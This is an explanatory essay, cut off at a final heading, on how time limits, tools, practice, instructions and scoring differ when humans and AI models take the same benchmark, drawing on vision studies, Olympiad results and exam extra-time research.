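# Matching time limits, tools and task familiarity when humans and AI models take the same test

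## What a human baseline is and how its test conditions can differ from a model's

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text a small piece at a time. A model run is one pass of one model through the benchmark, under one set of settings, that produces a score. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same benchmark under stated conditions.

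A model's score means little without a comparison. A score of 40% is not far above chance on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25% on average, but on research-level mathematics it might be more than most mathematicians could manage in an afternoon. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends human baselines because they help evaluators judge whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark quality, calls for the human score to be given alongside the score from random guessing.

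Journalists also want a human baseline, because it lets them present a model's result as a contest with people. In February 2026, Live Science reported in *Acing this new AI exam* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects, and compared this with around 90% for human experts. In July, The Decoder wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had solved five previously unsolved puzzle environments, four of them "at or above human level".

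The experts' 90% on the exam is for questions in their own fields, whereas the model had to answer questions in all of them. The exam's makers had also removed every submitted question that the models of the day could answer, which lowered those models' scores most and perhaps affected later models less. Both facts widen the gap in the experts' favour, and a reader who saw only the two percentages would not guess either of them.

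Claims like these are about how many answers are right. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from being human-like, which would mean making the errors people make and being unsure where people are unsure.

### One question as a model meets it

In an invented test question, a train leaves at 14:35 and the journey lasts 2 hours 50 minutes. The test-taker must choose the arrival time from (A) 16:25, (B) 17:15, (C) 17:25 and (D) 17:35.

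The model receives this question through a harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, gives it tools and manages its memory. The harness reads the question from a file, inserts it into a template and sends the resulting text, called the prompt, to the model. The template may add an instruction, such as to reply with a single letter, or it may add almost nothing. The plainest one in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contains only the question and, on the next line, the word "Answer:".

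A prompt can also include solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has none, while a few-shot prompt puts a few before the real question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives a translation example that *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints. The zero-shot prompt has an instruction to translate English into French, followed by the word "cheese". The few-shot prompt adds three finished pairs between the instruction and the word, including "sea otter" with "loutre de mer". The number of examples varies. For GPT-3 it was typically between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in the prompt. The examples don't retrain the model and are only more text for it to process before the question. For the train question, they would show both the sort of arithmetic involved and that the answer should be a single letter. Format familiarity means knowing how questions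 are posed and how answers must be given, apart from knowing the subject.

The evaluator can also prompt the model to show its working. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the solved examples include the intermediate steps. Here a step might be that 14:35 plus two hours is 16:35, and that another 50 minutes makes 17:25. The model then writes out steps for its own question before it answers. It continues from the steps it has already written, so a problem with more steps gets more computation. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a version without examples, in which the evaluator adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. The evaluator can therefore choose step-by-step reasoning independently of the number of examples. Newer "reasoning models" write out their working without being asked, and the evaluator controls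 how much through a setting for reasoning effort. According to the International Network, more effort generally raises scores and costs more.

If the harness offers a calculator, the model writes a request in a set format, the harness does the calculation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Searching the web and running code work in much the same way.

The harness then has to find the answer in the model's output. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis publishes the prompt templates for its tests and the search pattern that picks out the chosen letter. It also uses a second language model to check whether some free-form answers agree with the key. If a model writes "17:25" where the search pattern matches only a letter, the harness can mark a correct answer wrong. Output varies between attempts, so evaluators often ask each question several times.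 They may report the average or best-of-n, which counts a task as solved if any of n attempts solves it (technical papers usually call this "pass@k").

The harness normally starts each question with a fresh prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay frozen while it generates text. The model is therefore the same at question 200 as at question 1, with no practice or fatigue from the questions in between.

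### The same question as a person meets it

Researchers first have to decide whom to test. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) compared people with an image classifier at recognising a new kind of object from one picture. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded anyone who had taken part in their laboratory's earlier tasks. After data-quality checks, they had 134 participants. Ying and colleagues recruited 117 people on Prolific, a similar site, to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks. Both teams paid about 15 dollars an hour. Other baselines use far fewer people. Cowley and colleagues mention a claim of better-than-human image recognition that relied on a comparison with a single human annotator.

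The participant reads a consent notice and then the instructions, which can be worded differently from the model's prompt. Careful researchers first try the task on a few people to check whether they understand it. These trials are a form of elicitation, the work of getting the best performance a test-taker can give. Elicitation also includes rewriting a model's prompt and training or paying a person.

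One task in the study by Cowley and colleagues used eight screens. The first showed five classes of computer-generated object with five pictures of each, the second showed one picture from a new class, and the other six each showed an object to classify. Unlike a person, an algorithm can store every pixel of the earlier pictures. The researchers were not interested in that difference, so they put blurred reminders of the classes on the last six screens. For the train question, the equivalent decision is whether the person may use pencil and paper.

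People may take a test with a visible clock, and the test is called speeded if the time limit stops some of them from answering questions they could have answered. People can also feel rushed without a time limit. Mechanical Turk, for example, pays per finished task, so slow, careful workers earn less per hour. Cowley and colleagues tried to keep the pay fair by timing pilot participants and setting the rate from a low estimate of how many tasks a person could finish in an hour.

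The answer format can differ as well. Ying and colleagues kept the benchmarks' answer options but gave people a slider from 0 to 100 for each one, plus a second scale for their confidence. This suited their aim of recording gradations in judgement, but rating each option is a different task from choosing one.

A person's performance can change during a test. Someone who has worked out four timetable questions will probably do the fifth faster and better. This is the practice effect, the gain in score that comes from having done the same task or similar ones before. By the ninetieth question, boredom may have cancelled that gain. Cowley and colleagues used a tenth of their trials for attention checks and questions with obvious answers, to screen out careless participants. They split the rest evenly between easy and hard trials to keep people from getting discouraged.

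People also rarely take a whole benchmark. Giving them only some of the questions that the model answers is called item subsampling. Ying and colleagues drew 30 items at random from each of their nine benchmarks, while Cowley and colleagues picked 200 trials to represent a much larger set.

### The conditions that can differ

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) says people and AI systems should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The table covers those conditions and several others.

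| Condition | What people may have | What a model may have | Which side a mismatch can favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A limit, or pay that rewards speed | A cap on the length of its output, or none | A tight human limit favours the model; hours of human work against one brief reply favours people |
| References | Nothing, a textbook or the web | What it retains from training, and sometimes web search | The side that can look things up, or that has already memorised the source |
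| Tools | Paper, a calculator, perhaps an AI assistant | Whatever the harness supplies, such as code execution | The side with the better tools |
| Practice | None, a warm-up or years in the job | Similar questions in training | The side that has met the task or its format before |
| Instructions | One line, or a manual with worked cases | A bare prompt, or one with examples and scoring rules | The side that knows more exactly what earns a mark |
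| Attempts | Usually one; sometimes a vote among several people | One, an average of several or best-of-n | Best-of-n favours the model; a group vote usually favours people |
| Session length | Many questions in one sitting | Usually a fresh start for each question | Fatigue favours the model; learning along the way favours people |
| Questions given | A sample, or only those in a person's own field | Usually the full set | People if their share is easier than the rest, the model if it is harder |

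A mismatch in any row can favor either side. Giving only the model web search inflates its score, and giving only the humans a textbook inflates theirs. Some mismatches are also hard to detect afterwards because the published account leaves the condition out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from AI policy, where many thresholds refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the human baseline had help from AI. Matched conditions are test conditions that are the same or equivalent for humans and models in the respects that matter to the claim being made. Differences that don't matter to the claim can remain.

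### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions on tax rules, once each and without web search, and gets 74% right. Suppose forty bookkeepers could take the same test four times with no memory of the earlier sittings, and that only the time limit and the use of a tax handbook changed. The test is closed-book when they have no reference materials and open-book when they can use the handbook.

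| Bookkeepers' score | One minute per question | Five minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 58% | 71% |
| Open-book | 63% | 86% |

A newspaper could report that the model beats professional bookkeepers by 16 points, based on the first sitting, when the bookkeepers had one minute and no handbook. It could also report that the bookkeepers win by 12 points when they have five minutes and the handbook. Both reports would be accurate, since the people and the model are the same and only the bookkeepers' test conditions differ. Which of the four human figures to compare with the model's 74% depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm that wants to know how its staff perform at their desks, for example, would learn little from the 58%.

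The effect of the handbook also depends on the time limit. It raises the bookkeepers' scores by 5 points when they have one minute and by 15 when they have five, since finding the right page takes time. Adding the separate effects of the longer limit (13 points) and the handbook (5 points) to the 58% they score with neither gives an estimate of 76%, which is close to the model's score. With both, the bookkeepers actually score 86%.

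## What it means for conditions to be matched

Researchers who say they matched the conditions for people and a model can mean any of four things. The conditions may be identical, with the same wording, time and materials for both. They may be equivalent, which means they can differ as long as they make it about equally easy for each side to show the ability being tested. They may copy real work, so that people are tested as employees do the job and the model is tested as an employer would run it. Or each side may be tested at its best, with whatever time, training and tools produce its highest score.

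The invented tax test with 100 questions becomes four different tests, depending on the meaning.

| Meaning of "matched" | What the bookkeeper gets | What the model gets | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions | The questions as plain text, one minute each, no paper, no handbook | The same text, one minute each, no written working, no handbook | Which side scores higher under this exact procedure |
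| Equivalent conditions | Paper and enough time to read and think, but no handbook | Room to write out its working, but no handbook or web search | Which side can apply more tax rules unaided |
| Conditions of real work | Handbook, tax software and the firm's usual deadlines | The product that the firm would buy, with access to the same handbook | Which side would do the firm's work more accurately |
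| Each side at its best | Practice on the format, a bonus for correct answers and no clock | A carefully tuned prompt, the best tools and no cap on length | How high each side can score |

The model leads by 3 points under roughly equivalent conditions, with five minutes per question and no handbook for the bookkeepers. The bookkeepers scored 86% with the handbook, which is closer to how they really work, but the firm would have to test the model with a handbook too before comparing the scores.

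### "Same conditions, therefore a fair comparison"

Identical conditions have an obvious appeal. The argument for them has three premises.

1. The people and the model took the test under the same conditions.
2. The same conditions make the same demands on people and on a model.
3. If the demands are the same, a difference in scores reflects a difference in ability.

It follows that the side with the higher score has more of the ability. Each premise can fail.

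Humans and models that take the same exam often work under different conditions, because an exam paper fixes little besides the questions. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) takes its human scores from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and grades a model's programs with the contest's scoring. The students had five hours a day for three tasks, while the model gave one response per run. The study lists these differences next to the scores.

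At the International Mathematical Olympiad, students have two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. According to the company's account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems then spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025, the company's Gemini model reached gold without tools or internet access, but it had a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems and some hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. Students also study old solutions before the contest, so the collection matters most if the model could consult it while it worked.

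Outsiders may not be able to check whether conditions were matched. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the AI companies' methods or how much computing they used. Another objection in the article is that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, which it compares to students working separately and then choosing the best answer together.

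Even if a model had taken the same paper under the same time limit, the second premise would still be doubtful. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that problems are hard for people and AI systems for different reasons, but the score needed for a gold medal depends only on how the human contestants did. Problems that happened to suit AI systems and trouble students would therefore make gold easier for a model to reach. Images raise a similar problem. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while an image-recognition program can receive the whole picture at the same resolution, so the two can get different information from the same photograph.

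An experiment in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives reason for caution about the third premise. The researchers showed people and a neural network drawings of black lines and tested whether each could tell if the main line formed a closed shape. People were right 88% of the time and the network almost 100%. The researchers then varied the drawings without retraining the network. People still got 91% with white lines, but the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour. A second network, which could use only small patches of each drawing, had reached nearly 90% on the original test, so a high score there didn't require seeing the whole shape. The first network scored higher than people on that test without being better at recognising closed shapes.

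Differences in training can also make a comparison misleading. In *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, rats finished with higher scores than people on one of two visual tasks, and people scored higher on the other. The researchers attributed the rats' higher scores to the rule for deciding when a learner had mastered the task, which people could meet after a few dozen trials. They gave little weight to overall scores, which depended heavily on the procedure, and more to the fact that rats did better on one task and people on the other.

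Identical conditions are still useful because they are easy to describe and repeat, and they rule out some explanations for a gap in scores. They also make sense when a rule helps define what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects that xAI reported results with a Python tool on two mathematics competitions that contestants are supposed to take by hand. With code, a model can check thousands of cases on a problem whose author expected students to find a shortcut.

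### Demands that are not part of the ability

The second premise fails so often because a test of one ability usually calls on others. A written tax exam, for example, also requires reading and typing. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss such auxiliary task demands, which aren't part of the ability being tested, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They count a demand as genuine only if it lowers the score, and as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Typing isn't a genuine demand for a bookkeeper who types slowly but has plenty of time, because it doesn't lower the score. The arithmetic in a tax question may be hard for the bookkeeper, but it isn't auxiliary if the test is supposed to cover tax calculations.

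Their main example comes from Hu and Frank's grammar experiments. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can directly compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar takes more than favouring grammatical sentences. Researchers can't read such probabilities out of a person, so identical conditions would mean asking both people and models the question, and some models would seem to know less grammar than they do.

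Researchers can find it hard to agree on which demands are auxiliary. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the test-taker has to work out what MNO becomes (MNQ). Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on new puzzles of this and other kinds. When Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet, the models did worse, which the two researchers took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people also have to keep track of positions, but this may not hold them back, especially if they can see the reordered alphabet while they work.

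A defender of a model could explain away almost any failure this way. One can check the explanation by removing the suspected demand and testing again. If a model solves the puzzles once it has a tool for counting, then counting was the obstacle, though a critic could still insist that keeping count is part of making the analogy. If the model still fails, the explanation becomes much less plausible.

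People also face auxiliary demands. The Animal-AI Environment is a virtual world with tasks based on experiments with animals and children. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* warns that reaction times, how players interact with the world and how its objects look could make some tasks much harder than the physical ones they copy. Researchers who assumed people would find these tasks easy might hold AI systems to a standard that people don't meet. The demands can also be lighter for people than for models. In a dispute over nested grammar, for example, people had received training and the models had not.

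### Two hard cases: no paper, and one second

Suppose a researcher takes away people's pencil and paper because the model has none. The model can still write out its reasoning, so on the train question from the previous section it has the intermediate time of 16:35 in its text, while the person has to remember it. Banning pencil and paper looks like the same rule for both sides, but it stops only the person from writing down intermediate results.

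Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who can't solve a mathematics problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. They see limits on how much text a model can generate before it answers as the same kind of constraint. A model that fails a problem can sometimes solve it when allowed a longer chain of reasoning. So if the model may write out its working, the equivalent for a person is having paper. A researcher could instead withhold both, but the test would then measure what each can do without written steps.

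*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive abilities, is close to the first arrangement. Its human participants could use aids for calculation and recording, and could rest during the expected three to five hours, but they could not use AI tools or look up answers with a search engine. Paper isn't a perfect counterpart to a model's written reasoning, because a person can sketch a diagram on it and a model can produce many pages of working without getting tired.

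The other hard case is a model that answers the train question in one second. Giving a person one second would be identical treatment, but most people couldn't finish reading the question and would have to guess. The researcher would learn something about their reading speed and almost nothing about their arithmetic with times.

Very short time limits can be useful in vision research. Some image-recognition networks are purely feedforward, meaning that information passes through them in one direction, from image to label. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, suggests that these networks may correspond better to the fast, early stages of human vision than to slower, more flexible thinking. Showing people a picture only briefly makes them rely more on those early stages. This limit is based on a theory of human vision, not on how long the network takes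 to run. Funke and colleagues say that the length of time a picture stays on screen has no direct equivalent in an algorithm that keeps no memory from one moment to the next. They suggest choosing it according to the behaviour researchers want to study.

### Three proposals from Firestone

Firestone's argument rests on the distinction in his title between performance, which is what a test-taker does, and competence, which is the underlying knowledge or capacity. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Poor performance can also reflect a lack of competence. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered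 the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees differ from humans in their competence for language.

He makes three proposals for comparing people with machines.

- **Limit machines like humans.** Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network label a cat as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that fooled them anyway. The changes that worked added visible dog-like features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog. Some of the original difference had come from the eye and not from how people recognise objects.
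- **Limit humans like machines.** Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person could say "black and white bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people pick from such labels too, their choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict.
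- **Align the task to each.** Here researchers give each side a different version of the task, in the way that a psychologist rewards children with stickers and adults with money.

The case for the last proposal comes from work on recognising objects from small pieces of pictures. Ullman and colleagues found the smallest pieces that people could recognise, then made them slightly smaller or blurrier. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average, but the drop for the machines was only 0.14. They concluded that human vision depends on features that the machines didn't use. Funke and colleagues noticed that people and machines had both been tested on pieces chosen to suit people. They searched in the same way for the smallest pieces that a network could recognise, and the network's drop was 0.99. Their network was different from the one in the earlier study, so the choice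 of pieces may not explain the whole change. The result still undermines the claim that a sharp drop is unique to people.

Firestone doesn't expect one experiment to follow all three proposals, and following them doesn't guarantee the right answer. His example of a difference that remains under fair testing is judging whether two shapes are the same. People learn this from a few examples, while networks tested by Kim and colleagues stayed at or near chance, in one case after a million examples. Firestone checked the result against each of his proposals and found no superficial explanation. But Funke and colleagues trained a standard network to high accuracy on such problems with 28,000 examples. Their network was deeper than Kim's and had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. Firestone knew of an earlier paper by Funke's group and thought its solution was inefficient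 brute force.

With only 1,000 examples, the new network did worse on same-or-different problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. Funke and colleagues did not treat even this result as a difference between human and machine vision, because people take the test after a lifetime of seeing. Past experience is perhaps the hardest condition to match, since every adult has already compared shapes.

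### Principles and checks for a whole study

Firestone's proposals concern the limits on each side. Cowley and colleagues built on them with three principles for planning a whole study:

- design it around the differences and similarities between human and algorithmic cognition
- match the trials and their expected difficulty
- follow good practice from psychology, such as pilot tests and reports of how much people vary

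In the object-recognition study with blurred reminders, described in the previous section, Cowley and colleagues also controlled for past experience by using nonsense objects that nobody could have seen before and naming them with letters. On hard trials with classes that both sides had seen five times, the algorithm got 80% right and people 72%. For a class with only one earlier example, people got 70% and the algorithm 37%. This contrast is more convincing than either score alone, because an advantage that applied equally to both kinds of class, such as a better view of the pictures, couldn't easily explain why only the algorithm got much worse. Cowley and colleagues don't claim that the two sides were perfectly equivalent. For example, people may have compared the blurred images directly with the object they had to classify, although they were told to use them only as reminders.

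Funke and colleagues offer five checks, mostly for researchers who want to know how people and machines solve a task. They advise researchers to isolate the property of interest, align the test conditions, distinguish a mechanism that is enough for good performance from one that is necessary, test whether a finding holds in other settings, and resist interpreting a machine's behaviour in human terms. The checks on mechanisms and on other settings would catch the network that failed when lines changed colour, but matching the conditions, however closely, would not.

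One paper comparing humans and machines advises keeping instructions and procedures "as close as possible" for both. Its own experiment with pieces of pictures used a similar procedure to choose the pieces for each side, but the resulting pieces were different. Researchers therefore have to decide at what level conditions should be alike, such as the procedure for choosing test material or the material itself.

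### The case for leaving advantages in

One objection to matching conditions is that a model's speed, large memory and freedom from fatigue are part of the model, and users benefit from them every day. Researchers who cancel them out may end up comparing two test-takers that don't exist. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives some theoretical support to the human side of this objection. It argues that limited time, computation and communication shaped the problems human minds have to solve, and that many features of human intelligence follow from these limits, including rapid learning and the ability to break problems into parts. Someone who holds this view could say that a person with unlimited time and perfect notes is no longer a good example of human intelligence.

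Cowley and colleagues accept a version of the objection. They normally try to prevent unnecessary fatigue, but they allow that fatigue may be of interest when a study asks whether algorithms do better than people on very tiring tasks. For instance, a study of baggage screening at the end of a long shift would be pointless if the screeners kept taking breaks.

The objection is stronger for claims about results than for claims about what explains them. Firestone mentions programs that beat the best human players at complex video games while having a constant view of the whole map and superhuman response times. Those advantages count if the claim is that the program wins. But they could also explain its victories, so researchers would have to remove them to test whether the program plans better. Anyone who counts a model's natural advantages should also count people's, such as being able to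 ask a colleague or remember what went wrong with the last client.

### The claim decides the match

Therefore, none of the four meanings of "matched" is correct in general. A researcher has to start with the claim and work out which differences in conditions could make it false.

Equivalent conditions are usually best for testing a claim about ability, such as "this model reasons about tax rules better than bookkeepers". Auxiliary demands should be as light as possible on both sides, and neither side should have help that does the reasoning for it. Researchers also have to test people rather than assume what they can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls scoring nonhumans against an inflated conception of human competence "anthropofabulation". If the claim is that a model solves problems in a human-like way, accuracy is only part of the evidence. *Taming the Centaur(s)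 with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends also comparing patterns of errors and the time taken. A researcher who evened out the errors or the timing would remove what the claim is about. Ying and colleagues note that their recommendations for human-like AI may not apply in the same way where the goal is to surpass people, as in proving theorems.

To support a claim that a model could replace workers, a test must reproduce the conditions of real work. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) criticises a comparison of answers to medical questions, in which raters judged 78% of the answers from an early version of ChatGPT to be good or very good, but only 22% of those from physicians. The physicians' answers were replies on Reddit, a public discussion site. They are some evidence of the quality of free advice online, but poor evidence of what a doctor does for a patient in a clinic.

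*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, gave people conditions closer to those of a normal working day. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could question a simulated business user and use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On most tasks the AI agent scored below the better of the two people, and on three it did no better than either. Letting people use an assistant makes sense if programmers would have one at work. But the test then compares an AI system on its own with people who have AI help, so it can't show how people would do unaided. The agent's score was the average of three successful builds, which may overstate its performance if other builds failed. With two people per task, the human score depends a lot on who took part.

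Tests of misuse risk need deliberately unequal conditions. If the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, comparing the model with people working from memory would exaggerate what it adds, because the amateur would have textbooks, the internet and perhaps months to work. It is more useful to compare amateurs who have those ordinary resources with similar amateurs who also have the model. The model should be near its best, with good tools and carefully chosen prompts, because a determined person could put in that effort too. Comparing the model with experts instead tests whether it could supply knowledge that the amateur lacks. Since readers can't tell from the scores which comparison was made, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to describe what resources the human participants had.

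## How time limits change human scores

The hypothetical bookkeepers in the first section scored 13 points higher on the closed-book test when they had five minutes per question instead of one. This is the speed–accuracy trade-off, in which test-takers answer more accurately when they spend more time, up to a ceiling. A human baseline usually comes from a single time limit, so it doesn't show how scores would change with more or less time.

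### The shape of the curve

Psychologists often draw the trade-off as a curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and then levels off. A common formula for it is:

P(t) = c + (a − c)(1 − e^(−(t − d)/k))

P(t) is the chance of a correct answer after t minutes, and e is a mathematical constant of about 2.718. The other letters describe the person and the question:

- **c** is the accuracy that comes from guessing, such as 0.25 with four options.
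- **d** is the delay before accuracy starts to rise. A person who is still reading the question can only guess, so accuracy stays at c until d minutes have passed.
- **a** is the ceiling, the accuracy a person would reach with unlimited time. It is usually below 1, because extra minutes don't supply missing knowledge.
- **k** sets how slowly accuracy rises. In the first k minutes after the delay, a person closes about 63% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling. In the next k minutes they close 63% of what remains.

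Suppose an invented test has c = 0.25, a = 0.85, d = 1 minute and k = 4 minutes. At 3 minutes, 2 minutes have passed since the delay. Since e^(−2/4) is about 0.61, human scores have risen 39% of the way from 25% to 85%, to about 49%. At 9 minutes they have risen 86% of the way, to about 77%. The table compares these scores with a model's score of 65%.

| Minutes per question | People's average score | The model's position |
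|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40 points above people |
| 3 | 49% | 16 points above |
| 5 | 63% | 2 points above |
| 9 | 77% | 12 points below |
| 17 | 84% | 19 points below |
| No limit | 85% | 20 points below |

Humans and the model score the same with a time limit of about 5 minutes 24 seconds. A researcher can report that the model is above human level by allowing 3 minutes, or below it by allowing 9 minutes.

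The formula is a simplification because questions have different delays and ceilings, and an average over many of them can hide a few that need far longer than the rest. Most tests also have one overall time limit. Someone with an hour for 20 questions can answer the easy ones in a minute each and spend the remaining time on the hard ones, so they may score higher than with a strict limit of 3 minutes per question.

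### Hard limits, soft limits and limits nobody reaches

When a hard time limit ends a test before people have finished, the marks they lose depend partly on what they do about the questions they haven't reached. Suppose someone has 10 of 40 four-option questions left when time is nearly up, and would have got 85% of those ten right with more time. They lose 8.5 marks on average if they leave the ten blank, but only 6 if they guess them all in the last few seconds. Telling people to guess can therefore raise a human baseline a little, even though they don't know any more.

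A soft limit encourages people to move on but lets them continue. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used one in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which examined whether people and a model could do better together than either alone. Their participants were experienced fact checkers from Prolific. If someone spent more than 10 minutes on a question, a red border appeared around the answer submission area.

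A second limit, one hour in total for up to 17 questions, probably mattered more. It allowed about three and a half minutes per question if a participant got all 17, and anyone who used the full 10 minutes every time would have finished only six. Participants completed an average of 18 questions in about 53 minutes, or roughly 3 minutes each. (The average exceeds the stated maximum, perhaps because it includes attention checks.) Some questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, and others required reading a long document.

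Individual participants got 43.5% right on the main test set, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9%. Xu and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so it's unknown how much of the difference was due to it. An average so close to the full hour suggests that at least some people were short of time. A reader who noticed only the 10-minute limit would assume that most participants had much more time than they did. On the invented curve above, going from 3 to 10 minutes raises the score by about 30 points.

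Some time limits are so generous that almost nobody reaches them. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England. In one of those studies, most students finished a mathematics test within the standard 20 minutes, and doubling the time brought no statistically significant gain. Even a limit this generous may affect scores, because students might be less anxious, and so do better, if they know they have time to spare.

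One way to check whether a test is speeded is to count the questions people leave blank at the end, assuming they ran out of time. But this count misses people who notice that time is short, hurry, and finish with more mistakes. The professional definition that Cuff and colleagues quote covers this effect too, because it defines speededness as the degree to which scores depend on how fast people work as well as on whether their answers are correct. Under this definition, a test can be speeded even if everyone finishes it.

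### What extra time does in exams

The most direct way to test whether a time limit lowers scores is to give some people more time. Educational researchers have done this for decades, mainly because many exam boards give disabled students extra time and need to know whether it would help everyone else too.

*Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores* (Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline, 2003) examined the test makers' assumption that speed played only a minor role in the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools. Besides the real exam, 15,948 people took a research version of either the verbal or the quantitative test, with either the standard time or one and a half times as much. In the version of the study that Cuff and colleagues summarise, the extra time was 23 minutes on a 45-minute quantitative test and 15 minutes on a 30-minute verbal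 test. The extra time added about 7 points to scores on each test, on a scale from 200 to 800.

This is a small gain, about 1% of the range. On the invented curve, increasing the time by half adds 11 points if people start with 3 minutes per question, but less than 1 point if they start with 20. GRE points aren't percentages of correct answers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the average examinee was already near the flat part of the curve. That would be good for a human baseline, because the exact limit would hardly matter. However, a later summary, *Effect of Extra Time on Verbal and Quantitative GRE Scores* (Bridgeman, Cline and Hessinger, 2014), said that the results showed a need for more field trials to set suitable limits for the revised exam.

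Scores on other tests depend more clearly on time. ETS, the organisation behind the GRE, had about 300 prospective graduate students write one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. Scores were significantly higher with 60 minutes, and people who called themselves fast writers benefited as much as those who called themselves slow. So a researcher can't assume that a time limit has no effect on scores just because participants say they work quickly.

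Studies differ on who gains most from extra time. On the GRE's quantitative test, it helped lower-ability examinees slightly more. On the mathematics half of the SAT, a test for college applicants in the United States, the most able students gained most, according to Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*. Both results are possible if the gain depends on how far people are, when time runs out, from the score they could reach with unlimited time. Strong students who finish early have little left to gain. On a harder test, or one with a stricter time limit, the same students may still be working on problems they know how to solve, while weaker students have stopped because they don't know how to continue. Cuff and colleagues similarly argue that extra time can make up for slowness but not for a lack of knowledge.

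The effect of a time limit also depends on the type of question. One study in the review gave 30 university students mathematics problems with and without a time limit, which was set at 70% of the average time needed. Without the limit, the students made fewer errors on some complex problems, but their error rates on simple arithmetic didn't change. A timed human baseline that mixes both kinds of question would therefore be too low mainly on the complex ones, which are often the ones researchers care about.

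In many of these studies, everyone had the standard time first and extra time second, so scores may have improved partly because of practice. Baseline studies could easily repeat this weakness. An algebra experiment in the review avoided it by randomly assigning the order. Students with learning disabilities scored much higher on the second test if it was the one with extra time, but about the same on both tests if they had extra time first. One explanation is that practice added to the benefit of extra time in the first case and made up for losing that time in the second. The experiment included only 44 such students, so this evidence is only suggestive.

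More time occasionally lowers scores, which the formula doesn't allow for. Cuff and colleagues mention a few studies where this happened and suggest that students may have second-guessed themselves and changed right answers to wrong ones. ETS's *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* found that time and a half with separately timed sections helped students with and without disabilities, but it warned against giving too much time. People may therefore not do their best on a test with no time limit.

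Cuff and colleagues conclude that exams should not put ordinary candidates under significant time pressure unless speed is part of what the exam measures. The same rule works for human baselines. A strict time limit is reasonable when comparing live interpreters, who have to keep up with a speaker. It would be hard to defend when comparing legal reasoning, unless the claim is about advice that lawyers have to give on the spot.

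### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

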